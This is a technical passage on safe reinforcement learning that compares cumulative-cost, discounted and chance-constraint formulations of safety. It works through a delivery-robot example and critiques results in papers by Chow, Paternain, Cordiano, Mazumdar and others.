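The risk constraint in the linear program bounds an expected sum of costs. The cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ is $\kappa(x,a)$, the probability of entering the forbidden set on the next step, and the constraint limits the expected sum of these costs over the run. P-safety is therefore a constrained MDP with one particular cost. Constrained reinforcement learning allows any cost and several ways of adding it up. Whether a bound of 0.05 on the expected sum keeps the hitting risk at or below 0.05 depends on both choices.

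### Three forms of the constraint

In a CMDP, the expected sum of each separate cost $c$ must stay within its bound $d$. Three forms of the bound are common:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{discounted:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(X_t,A_t)\Big]\le d,\\
\text{finite-horizon:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N}c(X_t,A_t)\Big]\le d,\\
\text{total cost until absorption:}\quad & \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}c(X_t,A_t)\Big]\le d.
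\end{aligned}
$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. It is unrelated to the occupation measure $\gamma(x,a)$, which uses the same letter.

The bound $d$ limits a different quantity in each form. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in the forbidden set, and the process can leave that set. In the finite-horizon form, $d$ limits the expected number of unsafe steps among $N+1$, so $d=5$ with $N=99$ allows the agent to be unsafe 5% of the time on average. In the total-cost form, $d$ limits the expected number of unsafe steps per run, however long the run lasts. In the discounted form, the sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$, so $d=5$ again allows 5% of the time, but with early steps weighted more than late ones.

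Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the discounted form, with a lower bound on a utility instead of an upper bound on a cost. They stress that a CMDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, generally has no single stationary policy that is best from every starting state. The bound applies to the average over starting states, so a policy can violate it from a dangerous start if it satisfies it with enough margin from a safe one. If the starting distribution changes, the problem has to be solved again.

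Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the expected total cost until the process reaches a terminal state. They assume that this happens within a fixed number of steps, reasoning that most training runs have a time-out. One motivating case is maintenance, where a system can tolerate some average number of visits to a hazardous region. In their grid-world experiments they set the bound to 1 or 5. These values make sense for an expected sum, but would exclude nothing as limits on a probability, which never exceeds 1.

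### One charge per run

If the process stops on entering the forbidden set, total cost and hitting risk are the same thing. Let the cost be 1 for the step that takes the process into the forbidden set and 0 for every other step. The total for one run is

$$Z=\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\mathbf{1}[X_{t+1}\in U].$$

Only the last step of a run can contribute to $Z$, because the run ends as soon as the process enters $U$. So $Z$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and its expectation is the hitting risk.

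This cost depends on the next state, whereas the cost in a CMDP depends only on the current state and action. Replacing the indicator by its average, $\kappa(X_t,A_t)$, gives the cost in the linear program, whose expected sum is also the hitting risk. The two costs agree only on average. For example, if an always-slow run reaches the target safely after 30 steps, its $\kappa$ costs sum to 0.03, while $Z$ is 0.

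### Counting violations when the process continues

Many simulators let the process carry on after a violation and charge for every unsafe step. Let $M$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run. Since $M$ is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs, its expectation is at least the probability of a violation. More exactly,

$$\mathbb{E}[M]=\mathbb{P}[M\ge1]\times\mathbb{E}[M\mid M\ge1].$$

The expected number of unsafe steps is the probability that a run has any, multiplied by the average number in runs that do. Since that average is at least one, a policy that keeps the expected number at or below $p$ also keeps the probability at or below $p$. Chow and colleagues prove this for runs that end at a terminal state, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves it for a fixed horizon, following Ono and colleagues (2015). The argument requires that costs are never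 negative, because an agent could otherwise accumulate negative costs through safe behaviour and use them to offset a violation.

A bound on the expected count can be far too strict. Suppose a robot that falls down the stairwell lies there for ten steps before someone picks it up, and each of those steps costs 1. Under the always-slow policy, the robot falls in one run out of 100, so the probability of a violation is 0.01 but the expected count is 0.1. This policy exceeds a bound of 0.05 on the expected count, and since it is the safest policy, no policy meets the bound.

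We could raise the bound to 0.5, ten times the permitted probability. If every fall lasts exactly ten steps, this bound is equivalent to a hitting risk of 0.05. But a policy that can shorten its violations to a single step can have one in half of all runs and still satisfy the bound. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to expected-cost constraints in general, which allow a violation in every run provided the total stays under the threshold.

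Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, work out how tight the bound has to be over a fixed horizon. They write the constraint in terms of the average fraction of time that the agent is safe. To guarantee a violation probability of at most $\delta$ over the times $0,\dots,N$, this fraction must be at least

$$1-\frac{\delta}{N+1},$$

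which is the same as an expected count of at most $\delta$. For 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, the agent must be safe 99.95% of the time. Asking for 95% would allow five unsafe steps in every run.

They also show that such a policy exists if some policy has a violation probability of at most $\delta/(N+1)$, here 0.0005, because even if every violation lasted the whole horizon, the expected count would be at most $\delta$. This condition is not necessary, since a policy with a much higher violation probability may also meet the bound if its violations are short.

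### Charging only the first violation

The expected cost again equals the probability of a violation if only the first violation in each run is counted. Chow and colleagues do this by adding a binary variable to the state, which is 1 until the process has visited the forbidden set and 0 afterwards, and multiplying the cost by it. Each run then has a total cost of at most 1. The variable must change one step after the violation, because if both happened at the same step, the product would always be 0 and every policy would satisfy the constraint. Chow and colleagues' transition probabilities have the right timing, but their recursion for the variable sets it to 0 one step too early.

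Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) do the same without an end time in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*. They use one variable that stays 1 as long as the whole path has been safe, and a second that is 1 only at the first unsafe step. A run can have only one first violation, so the second variable sums to 1 over the run if there is ever a violation and to 0 otherwise. Its expected sum is therefore the probability of ever having a violation.

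A cumulative constraint can therefore express a probabilistic one exactly if there is no discounting and the state records whether a violation has already occurred. Recording this at most doubles the number of states.

The conversion applies only to the constraint. The objective stays the same, and it may favour failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) illustrates this with a one-step problem. One action has a cost of 0 and always leads to an unsafe state, while the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the permitted probability of failure is 0.75, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses the first action half the time, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 and a failure probability of exactly 0.75. To remove this incentive, the paper changes the problem so that it optimises over safe trajectories only.

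### The price of using the count

Designers often bound the count all the same, because standard learning algorithms already estimate and optimise expected sums. Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by doing so. Let $V_{\text{prob}}$ be the best reward when the probability of a violation over the horizon is at most $\delta$, and $V_{\text{count}}$ the best reward when the expected count is at most $\delta$. Then

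$$V_{\text{count}}\;\le\;V_{\text{prob}}\;\le\;V_{\text{count}}+\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the count bound also meets the probability bound. For the right inequality, consider a policy whose probability of a violation is at most $\delta$. At each time it is unsafe with probability at most $\delta$, so on average it is unsafe for at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time. The count bound allows a fraction $\delta/(N+1)$. The difference is $\delta N/(N+1)$, and multiplying it by $\lambda$ bounds the loss in reward. Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the count constraint, the rate at which the best reward rises when the constraint on unsafe time is slightly relaxed. If that rate is one unit of reward per extra percentage point of unsafe time, then $\lambda=100$, and with $\delta=0.05$ and 100 steps the loss is at most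 4.95 units.

The result assumes a policy class that can represent any rule for choosing actions from states. Chen and colleagues also warn that $\lambda$ depends on $\delta$. A stricter limit makes $\delta$ smaller but may make $\lambda$ larger, so the loss need not shrink in proportion to $\delta$. If no policy meets the count bound, as with the robot that lies on the stairs for ten steps, there is no $V_{\text{count}}$ to compare with.

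*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) constructs a family of constraints that ranges from a bound on the expected number of violations to a bound on the probability of any violation. Each constraint is equivalent to requiring that the expected number of windows of $w$ consecutive steps within the horizon that contain a violation be at most $\delta$. With $w=1$, this bounds the expected number of violations. With $w=N+1$, there is only one window, so it bounds the probability of any violation. Every choice of $w$ keeps that probability at or below $\delta$, because any violation falls in at least one window.

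However, lengthening the window does not always bring the constraint closer to the probability. Suppose the horizon is 100 steps. A run that enters the forbidden set at step 11 and stays there makes 90 windows of length 1 unsafe, 51 of length 50, and one of length 100, so the constraint gets closer to the probability as the window lengthens. But a run whose only unsafe step is step 50 makes one window of length 1 unsafe and 50 of length 50. An intermediate window is therefore stricter than the plain count for brief violations. Chen and Paternain use intermediate windows mainly because estimates based on the whole run vary more from sample to sample.

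### Discounting as a random stop

Discounting can be interpreted as a risk of interruption. Suppose that after each step, whatever the agent does, an outside event ends the run with probability $1-\gamma$. The run then reaches time $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum up to the interruption. Paternain and colleagues use this equivalence to pass between the finite-horizon and discounted forms, but they give the probability of reaching time $t$ as $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$, which is the probability that the interruption comes exactly at $t$. The extra factor doesn't change which policy has the highest reward, but it would make a constraint's threshold wrong by a factor of ten when $\gamma=0.9$.

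If real interruptions occur at that rate, the discounted bound is a correct bound on the hitting risk. Otherwise it leaves out the failures that would have happened after the imaginary interruption. To see how many, let the process stop on entering the forbidden set, let the cost be $\kappa$, and let $F$ be the time at which the agent takes the fatal action. The discounted sum $D$ and the hitting risk $S$ are then related by

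$$D=S\times\mathbb{E}[\gamma^F\mid\text{failure}].$$

The later the failures tend to come, the more $D$ understates the risk. In the two-action example, an agent that uses "fast" with probability $\alpha$ at every step has

$$D=\frac{0.001+0.049\,\alpha}{1-\gamma\,(0.9-0.4\,\alpha)}.$$

| Policy | Mean duration | Hitting risk | $D$ with $\gamma=0.9$ | $D$ with $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
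| Always slow | 10 | 0.010 | 0.0053 | 0.0092 |
| "Fast" with probability 0.138 (4/29) | 6.44 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| "Fast" with probability 0.274 | 4.77 | 0.069 | 0.050 | 0.066 |
| Always fast | 2 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.099 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the imaginary interruption comes after ten steps on average, which is also the average length of an always-slow run. The discounted sum leaves out falls that come after the interruption, which are nearly half of the always-slow robot's falls but only 9% of the always-fast robot's. A designer who bounds the discounted sum by 0.05 would accept the policy in the third row, whose real risk is 0.069.

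An agent can also lower its discounted sum by postponing danger. A robot that moves slowly for four steps and fast after that has almost the same hitting risk and mean duration as the robot in the third row, but its discounted sum is 0.042 instead of 0.050. Even a robot certain to fall at its thirtieth step, and not before, would meet the bound, with $D=0.9^{29}\approx0.047$.

Cordiano and colleagues have the opposite mismatch. They discount the objective but not the constraint, and point out that the best policy may then vary with time. They add the current value of $\gamma^t$ to the state so that the agent can take it into account.

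### How far discounting can mislead

If no run lasts longer than $T$ steps, the fatal action comes at time $T-1$ at the latest. Every failure then has a weight of at least $\gamma^{T-1}$ and at most 1, so

$$\gamma^{T-1}S\;\le\;D\;\le\;S.$$

Requiring $D\le\gamma^{T-1}p$ therefore guarantees $S\le p$. Since $\gamma^{T-1}\ge1-(T-1)(1-\gamma)$, $D$ understates $S$ by at most $(T-1)(1-\gamma)S$. The discounted sum is a good substitute for the hitting risk when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is much greater than the length of the longest run.

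If $\gamma$ is too low for the length of the run, the corrected threshold may be useless. Suppose a time-out ends the robot's run after 30 steps and the permitted risk is 0.05. With $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold becomes 0.0024, which even a robot that always moves slowly exceeds. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 0.037, which allows some fast steps.

Without a time-out, the two-action example has no maximum duration, but the bound can use the average time of failure instead. Let $m$ be the mean of $F$ among the runs that fail. Because $\gamma^F$ is a convex function of $F$, its mean over those runs is at least $\gamma^m$, so $S\le D/\gamma^m$. For always slow, $m=9$ and the bound is 0.0136, compared with a true risk of 0.01. Because $m$ depends on the policy, this bound can be used to check a given policy but not to set a threshold in advance.

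Paternain and colleagues prove a similar result for a process that continues after a violation and has no end. If

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}[X_t\in U]\le\gamma^{T}\delta,$$

the probability of a violation up to time $T$ is at most $\delta$. Every term up to $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so the expected number of unsafe steps up to then is at most $\delta$. The theorem guarantees nothing after $T$. It is also demanding: a suitable policy is sure to exist if some policy's probability of ever being unsafe is at most $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\delta$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $T=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 0.00018. For $T=1000$ it is about two in a hundred million.

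When a process can visit unsafe states more than once, the expected discounted number of visits can be higher or lower than the probability of a violation, because counting repeat visits overstates that probability and discounting understates it. The survey lists a bound on this discounted count as a popular formulation in robotics, but the survey's proof that bounding the count also bounds the probability applies only without discounting.

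### From a total budget to a limit at each step

The survey covers seven constraint formulations and defines two main relations between them. One formulation can be transformed into another if every constraint of the first kind has a counterpart of the second kind that allows exactly the same policies. The first is a conservative approximation of the second if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, as with the undiscounted count and the probability.

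One of the survey's results is that a bound on the expected total cost can be transformed into bounds on the expected cost at each step. The proof tracks the remaining budget, which starts at $d$ and falls as costs arise. If costs are non-negative, the expected total stays within $d$ exactly when the expected cost at each step is at most the expected remaining budget. This equivalence is correct, but the expected remaining budget depends on the policy, whereas the step-by-step formulation is defined for given limits.

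In general, no set of fixed limits on the cost at each step is equivalent to a budget on the total. Suppose there are two steps and a total budget of 1, without discounting. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another does the reverse. Both are within the budget, so the limit at each step must be at least 1 to allow them. But those limits also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both steps, which exceeds the budget with a total of 2.

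The survey makes the same conversion for a stricter requirement, that the total cost of a run stay within the budget with probability one. In this case the agent can observe the remaining budget during the run. When the state includes that number, the agent can check before each action whether the action's cost fits within what remains, and the limits no longer depend on the policy.

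## Bounding the probability of a violation over a fixed horizon

A chance constraint sets a limit and the largest share of runs that may break it. It lies between a bound on expected cost, which guarantees little about any single run, and a bound that must hold with probability one, which allows no exceptions. Space missions already use such requirements. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the trajectory by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) cites these thresholds in arguing that spacecraft should manage such risks on board.

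### Individual, joint and accumulated-cost constraints

Over a horizon of $N$ steps, a chance constraint can take three forms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{individual:}\quad & \mathbb{P}^\pi[X_t\in U]\le\delta_t\quad\text{for each }t=0,\dots,N,\\
\text{joint:}\quad & \mathbb{P}^\pi[X_t\in U\text{ for some }t\le N]\le\delta,\\
\text{accumulated cost:}\quad & \mathbb{P}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N}c(X_t,A_t)>d\Big]\le\delta.
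\end{aligned}
$$

A policy that meets the joint constraint also meets every individual constraint with $\delta_t=\delta$, because a run that is unsafe at time $t$ is unsafe at some time. The converse fails. Suppose a machine is down for one step in every 20, and we start watching it at a random point in its cycle. It is down with probability 0.05 at each step, but every stretch of 20 steps contains a failure.

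*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) argues that joint constraints are generally more meaningful for a task of finite length. Individual constraints, which the paper calls stage-wise, are popular for controllers that run indefinitely, since the probability of staying safe forever is often zero.

An accumulated-cost constraint suits a resource that can run out. Suppose the delivery robot's battery lasts 20 steps, each step in the corridor costs 1, and the horizon is 30 steps. The always-slow policy takes ten steps on average, yet it drains the battery in 12% of runs ($0.9^{20}\approx0.12$). A tight enough bound on the mean could in principle prevent such a high failure rate. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds $d$ is at most its mean divided by $d$, so a mean of one step would guarantee a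 probability of at most 0.05. But no policy has a mean below two steps. The always-fast policy has a mean of two and drains the battery about once in a million runs.

If $c$ is 1 in the forbidden set and 0 elsewhere, setting $d=0$ turns the accumulated-cost constraint into the joint one. The conversion also works in the other direction if the state includes the running total of the cost, which *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* adds for use in its objective. If costs are never negative, the process can't leave the set of states whose total exceeds $d$, so the accumulated-cost constraint is a joint constraint with that set as the forbidden set. This enlarges the state space. For whole-number costs, each original state becomes $d+2$ states, one for each total from 0 to $d$ and one for anything higher. Costs that can take any value need a grid.

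### From a fixed horizon to the whole task

The joint constraint is a statement about the first exit time from the safe states, which is the hitting time $\tau_U$ of the forbidden set. A run contains a violation by time $N$ exactly when $\tau_U\le N$, so the constraint reads

$$S_N:=\mathbb{P}^\pi[\tau_U\le N]\le\delta.$$

If the process stops in the target set, a run that reaches the target first has $\tau_U=\infty$. Lengthening the horizon can only add failures, so $S_N$ rises with $N$, and its limit is the hitting risk $S$. The difference is the probability of a failure that comes after the horizon. Any such run must still be going at time $N$, so

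$$0\le S-S_N=\mathbb{P}^\pi[N<\tau_U<\infty]\le\mathbb{P}^\pi[\tau>N].$$

In the two-action example, the remaining risk in the working state is $S$ no matter how long the run has lasted, so the gap equals $S$ times the probability that the run is still going.

| Policy | Risk within 5 steps | Risk within 20 steps | Hitting risk | Still running after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 59% |
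| "Fast" with probability 0.138 (4/29) | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 43% |
| "Fast" with probability 0.274 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 31% |
| Always fast | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 3% |

A designer who allows a risk of 0.05 over five steps would accept the policy in the third row, which fails in almost 7% of runs. The same policy passed the discounted test with $\gamma=0.9$ for a similar reason, since both tests give little or no weight to late failures. An agent can exploit a horizon even more easily than a discount factor. If the robot moves slowly for five steps and fast from then on, its five-step risk is 0.004, the same as if it always moved slowly, but its hitting risk is 0.063.

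Therefore, p-safety with $p=\delta$ is the stricter requirement when the process stops in the target. To derive p-safety from a joint constraint, we need a bound on the fraction of runs that outlast the horizon. If this fraction is at most $\eta$ under every policy, then requiring $S_N\le p-\eta$ guarantees $S\le p$. In the two-action example, at most $0.9^N$ of runs outlast $N$ steps, and their remaining risk is at most 0.1, so a horizon of 44 steps brings the gap $S-S_N$ below 0.001 for every policy.

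The comparison changes if the process continues after reaching the target, as when the robot goes back for another parcel. The hitting risk excludes a fall on the second trip, while the joint constraint includes it if it happens within the horizon. The joint constraint may then be stricter.

### Remembering a past violation

The current state shows whether a run has failed if the run ends at the first violation. If the process continues instead, the best action can depend on whether a violation has already occurred, which the state may not show.

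Suppose someone puts the robot back in the corridor after each fall, at no cost, and the run continues until the robot reaches the target. The probability of at least one fall must not exceed 0.05. Before the first fall, the robot may use "fast" with probability $4/29$, as before. After the first fall, the run already counts as a failure, so further falls don't affect the constraint, and using "fast" every time minimizes the running cost. The robot's working state is the same in both cases, so a stationary policy based only on that state must use the same action probabilities before and after a fall. Its mean running cost is 6.78, compared with 6.56 for a policy that also takes into account whether the robot has fallen.

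The same difficulty appears in the algebra. In the product of indicators that expresses safety, the contribution of the last step depends on all the earlier ones, whereas dynamic programming needs a value that depends only on the current state. Schmid and colleagues restore this property with a flag $b_t$ much like Chow and colleagues' binary variable. It starts at 1 in a safe state and follows the rule

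$$b_{t+1}=b_t\,\mathbf{1}[X_{t+1}\notin U].$$

The final flag $b_N$ equals the whole product, so the joint constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}^\pi[1-b_N]\le\delta$, which bounds an expected cost that the agent incurs once, at the end. The problem becomes a CMDP if each pair of state and flag is treated as a single state.

To solve the problem, Schmid and colleagues put a price $\lambda$ on failure and minimise

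$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{cost}]+\lambda\,\mathbb{P}^\pi[\text{violation}].$$

For a fixed penalty on violations, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which the method solves backwards from the last step. Raising the penalty never makes the minimising policy riskier, so the method searches by bisection for the lowest penalty that yields a policy within the bound.

The risk may jump at the critical penalty. If the two-action task runs to its end, this is the penalty of about 88.9 steps found earlier, at which the minimising policy switches from always fast to always slow. Schmid and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in general chooses at random, once at the start, between two deterministic policies that use the state, the flag and the time. In this case, that policy is the lottery policy that matched the solution of the linear program.

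### Dividing the risk among the steps

An older approach does without the flag. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi[X_t\in U\text{ for some }t\le N]\le\sum_{t=0}^{N}\mathbb{P}^\pi[X_t\in U].$$

A planner can therefore replace a joint constraint with individual ones whose limits add up to no more than $\delta$. A Tech Briefs account of work by Ono and Kuwata at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calls this division of the joint risk risk allocation. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same rule because individual constraints often have a simple formula. Suppose a vehicle's position at a given time is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and must stay on one side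 of a wall. A risk limit of 0.02 at that time requires the planned position to be at least $2.05\sigma$ from the wall, and a limit of 0.05 requires at least $1.64\sigma$. An ordinary optimiser can handle these safety margins in place of the probabilities. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) built a planner, p-Sulu, that guarantees an acceptable probability of success, and tried it in simulations of a personal aircraft and of a cargo spacecraft approaching a rendezvous.

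How the planner divides the risk affects which policies it can find. Suppose the delivery robot may fall with probability at most 0.10 within five steps, and the planner allots 0.02 to each step. Under always fast, the probabilities that the robot falls at steps one to five are

$$0.05,\quad 0.025,\quad 0.0125,\quad 0.00625,\quad 0.003125.$$

Their sum is 0.097, so always choosing "fast" meets the joint constraint. It fails under the equal division because the first two steps exceed their shares by a total of 0.035, even though the last three leave 0.038 unused. The fastest stationary policy that fits the equal shares chooses "fast" with probability 0.39. It takes 3.9 steps on average instead of two and uses only 0.060 of the permitted 0.10.

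In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed a remedy called iterative risk allocation. The planner solves the problem with one division of the risk among the steps, moves unused risk to the steps where the limit prevents a better plan, and solves the problem again.

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, trace chance-constrained dynamic programming to the operation of reservoirs. This method can avoid fixed shares. Ono and colleagues bound only the sum of the per-step violation probabilities, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. Every policy that meets this bound also meets the joint constraint. Because the sum is additive, they can add a penalty $\lambda$ for each unsafe step and solve the resulting problem by ordinary dynamic programming. A root-finding algorithm then adjusts the penalty, typically in 10 to 30 rounds.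 Ono and colleagues ran the method on real Martian terrain data with four million states at each time step.

Their search returns a policy for a single penalty, so it can't produce the lottery described above. In the two-action example, with the task run to its end and a limit of 0.05, the search would settle just above the critical penalty and return the policy that always chooses the slow action, which takes 10 steps instead of 6.44.

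The union bound can also overestimate risk by counting one failure several times. Ono and colleagues cite a result that the overestimate is of order $\delta^2$ if failures at different steps are independent. For two independent failures with probability 0.05 each, the bound is 0.10 and the probability of at least one failure is 0.0975. But independence is a strong assumption when each step depends on earlier ones. If the always-fast robot stays where it fell and every step there counts as unsafe, the probabilities of being unsafe at steps one to five are 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875, 0.094 and 0.097. They add up to 0.40, about four times the true risk. The five probabilities in the earlier list avoid this because they count only the robot's first fall, which happens at most once per run. A planner that counts first falls still needs to divide the risk sensibly, but the union bound is then exact.

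### A joint constraint with no final step

Cordiano and colleagues apply the flag to a process that never stops. Their agent minimises a discounted cost and must remain safe at every future time with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. There is no last step at which to read the flag, which they call $\xi_t$, so they charge for the first violation through the second variable described earlier:

$$\psi_{t+1}=\xi_t-\xi_{t+1}.$$

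The dual problem again puts a price on failure. For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent minimises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma^t\,\ell(X_t,A_t)+\lambda\,\psi_t\big)\Big],$$

which is an unconstrained problem once the state includes the flags and the current value of $\gamma^t$. If $R_k$ is the risk of the resulting policy, the next price is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha_k(R_k-\varepsilon)\},$$

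where the step size $\alpha_k$ shrinks over time. The price rises when the policy is too risky and falls when it is safer than it needs to be. It depends on the starting state, because the constraint covers the whole run, and it grows without limit from a start where no policy meets the bound.

Solving the dual problem gives the same optimal cost as solving the original, provided some policy has a risk strictly below $\varepsilon$. The proof lets the agent choose at random between a safer and a riskier policy. The agent can then reach any weighted average of their costs and risks, so the lowest achievable cost is a convex function of the permitted risk. At any point on this curve, a single Lagrange multiplier is therefore enough to describe the trade-off between cost and risk.

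Cordiano and colleagues also claim that the price updates converge to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the bound. This can't hold in general. The one-step problem in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* has two actions, a free one that always fails and one that costs 1 and fails half the time. The best policy chooses between them by a coin toss. The free action alone breaks the bound, and the other alone costs twice as much as the coin toss. The price settles at 2, where both actions have the same total of cost plus price times risk. The proof wrongly assumes that the risks $R_k$ converge, whereas here they keep jumping between 1 and 0.5. When a problem has continuous noise, the noise can often provide the randomness that the coin toss provides here, so the flaw may matter little in Cordiano and colleagues' own test.

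For continuous states, two neural networks replace exact dynamic programming. The first learns the cost of continuing after a violation, when safety no longer counts. The second learns the combined cost and penalty from states where no violation has happened yet, for penalty weights from 0 to 400. Training uses 200 sampled positions, half of them close to the obstacle. Before a run, the controller looks up the best penalty weight for the starting position, and at each step it only compares actions one step ahead.

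The test is a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed towards a destination and must avoid a rectangular obstacle with probability at least 0.9. The comparison is with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Wang and Gros knew of no stochastic version of that method that rigorously guarantees a joint constraint over a whole mission. The version in the test plans six steps ahead and requires the plan to avoid the obstacle in 25 sampled sequences of noise. From one starting position, simulated runs of 30 steps gave these results:

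| Controller | Share of runs that hit the obstacle | Mean discounted cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.045 | 528.3 | 0.01 s |
| Model predictive control | 0.17 | 672.0 | 2.94 s |

The comparison somewhat favors the learned controller. Its computing time excludes training, and Cordiano and colleagues acknowledge that 25 noise sequences were too few for the rival method to meet the bound. They also cut off the rival method's solver after 10 seconds. Part of the cost difference comes from runs that hit the obstacle, because after a collision the learned controller takes the lowest-cost route regardless of safety.

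A wider test of the learned controller used 500 runs from each of 185 starting positions. The share of runs with a violation was within the limit of 0.1 for 168 positions, between 0.1 and 0.2 for 11, and above 0.2 for six, with a worst case of 0.71. Sampling error could explain some of the 11 but not the six. The mathematical guarantee covers an exact solution of the dual problem, which a network trained on 200 positions only approximates.

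It may seem that no agent could satisfy an infinite-horizon constraint if the noise is unbounded, since a large enough shock can always come. Cordiano and colleagues show that it can. Suppose a controller steers the system towards a safe resting point so that the mean squared distance from it at time $t$ is at most $C\rho^t$, with $\rho<1$. This is possible when the noise shrinks as the system settles. If every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least $a$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of being unsafe at time $t$ by $C\rho^t/a$. Summing over all times bounds the probability of ever being unsafe by

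$$\frac{C}{a(1-\rho)}.$$

The bound is finite, and it is small if the system starts near its resting point. A positive risk at every step need not make failure certain.

### Safety at each instant and certain failure

A 2018 paper by El Chamie and colleagues bounds the probability of being in each state at a given time. Mazumdar and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the risk of a violation still accumulates over time under such a bound. By their Lemma 1, a process whose policy meets the bound will eventually visit an unsafe state with probability 1. They use the lemma to motivate a definition of safety with a stopping time.

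The lemma assumes that the unsafe set is terminal (the process never leaves it) and that there is no target set. The proof sets $b=\mathbb{P}[X_t\in U]$ and gives the probability of failing at step $t$ as $(1-b)^{t-1}b$. These probabilities sum to 1 over all $t$.

The formula is correct if $b$ is the constant probability of failing at each step, *given survival so far*. The lemma's premise, however, concerns the unconditional probability of being in the unsafe set at time $t$. With a constant conditional risk of 0.01, the unconditional probability is $1-0.99^t$, which passes 0.05 at the sixth step and approaches 1. Such a process eventually fails, but its unconditional probability of being unsafe also eventually exceeds any fixed limit below 1.

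If the limit $d$ holds at all times and the process never leaves the unsafe set, the conclusion is the opposite of the lemma's. A run is then in the unsafe set at time $t$ exactly when it has failed by time $t$, so

$$\mathbb{P}^\pi[\tau_U<\infty]=\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{P}^\pi[X_t\in U]\le d.$$

The individual constraints together amount to a joint constraint over an infinite horizon. For example, if the robot is always slow, the probability that it has fallen by any given time never exceeds 0.01, and neither does its probability of ever falling. The lemma still fails without a target set, because we can relabel the target as a working state that the process never leaves. If the limit applies at only one instant, as the wording of the lemma suggests, it implies nothing about later times. The same robot meets the limit at that instant and still usually avoids falling.

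Whether failure is certain depends on the conditional risks. If $h_t$ is the probability of failing at step $t$ after surviving until then, the probability of surviving forever is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t).$$

When every $h_t$ is below 1, the product $\prod_t (1 - h_t)$ is zero exactly when the sum of the $h_t$ is infinite. The sum is infinite if the risk is constant and positive, but finite if the risk halves at each step. If the task ends and the conditional risk $h_t$ is at most $b$ at every step, the probability of a violation before the end is at most $b$ times the mean duration.

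The lemma's conclusion can be true when the process can leave the unsafe set. Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. It always meets a per-step limit of 0.01, yet 63% of runs contain a violation within 100 steps, and a violation is certain in the long run. Mazumdar and colleagues describe El Chamie and colleagues' requirement as one without terminal states, and their warning makes sense in that setting. But the lemma makes the unsafe set terminal, and a limit that holds at all times then does control the total risk.

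## When the process may never stop

A run can avoid failure without reaching the target. The robot's wheels may jam, or the agent may keep choosing an action that changes nothing. Such a run never enters the forbidden set, so it adds nothing to the hitting risk. Several earlier results assume that such runs can't happen, including the one that a stationary policy is as good as any other.

### Three assumptions about stopping

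Let $\tau$ again be the time at which the process first enters the target or the forbidden set. Work on the hitting risk makes one of three assumptions about it:

- Bounded duration: some number $\tau_{\max}$ exists such that every run ends within $\tau_{\max}$ steps.
- Certain termination: every run ends with probability one under every policy, though it may take arbitrarily long.
- Possible non-termination: under some policies, a run has a positive probability of going on forever.

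The 2024 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues assumes bounded duration, whereas the two-action example has only certain termination.

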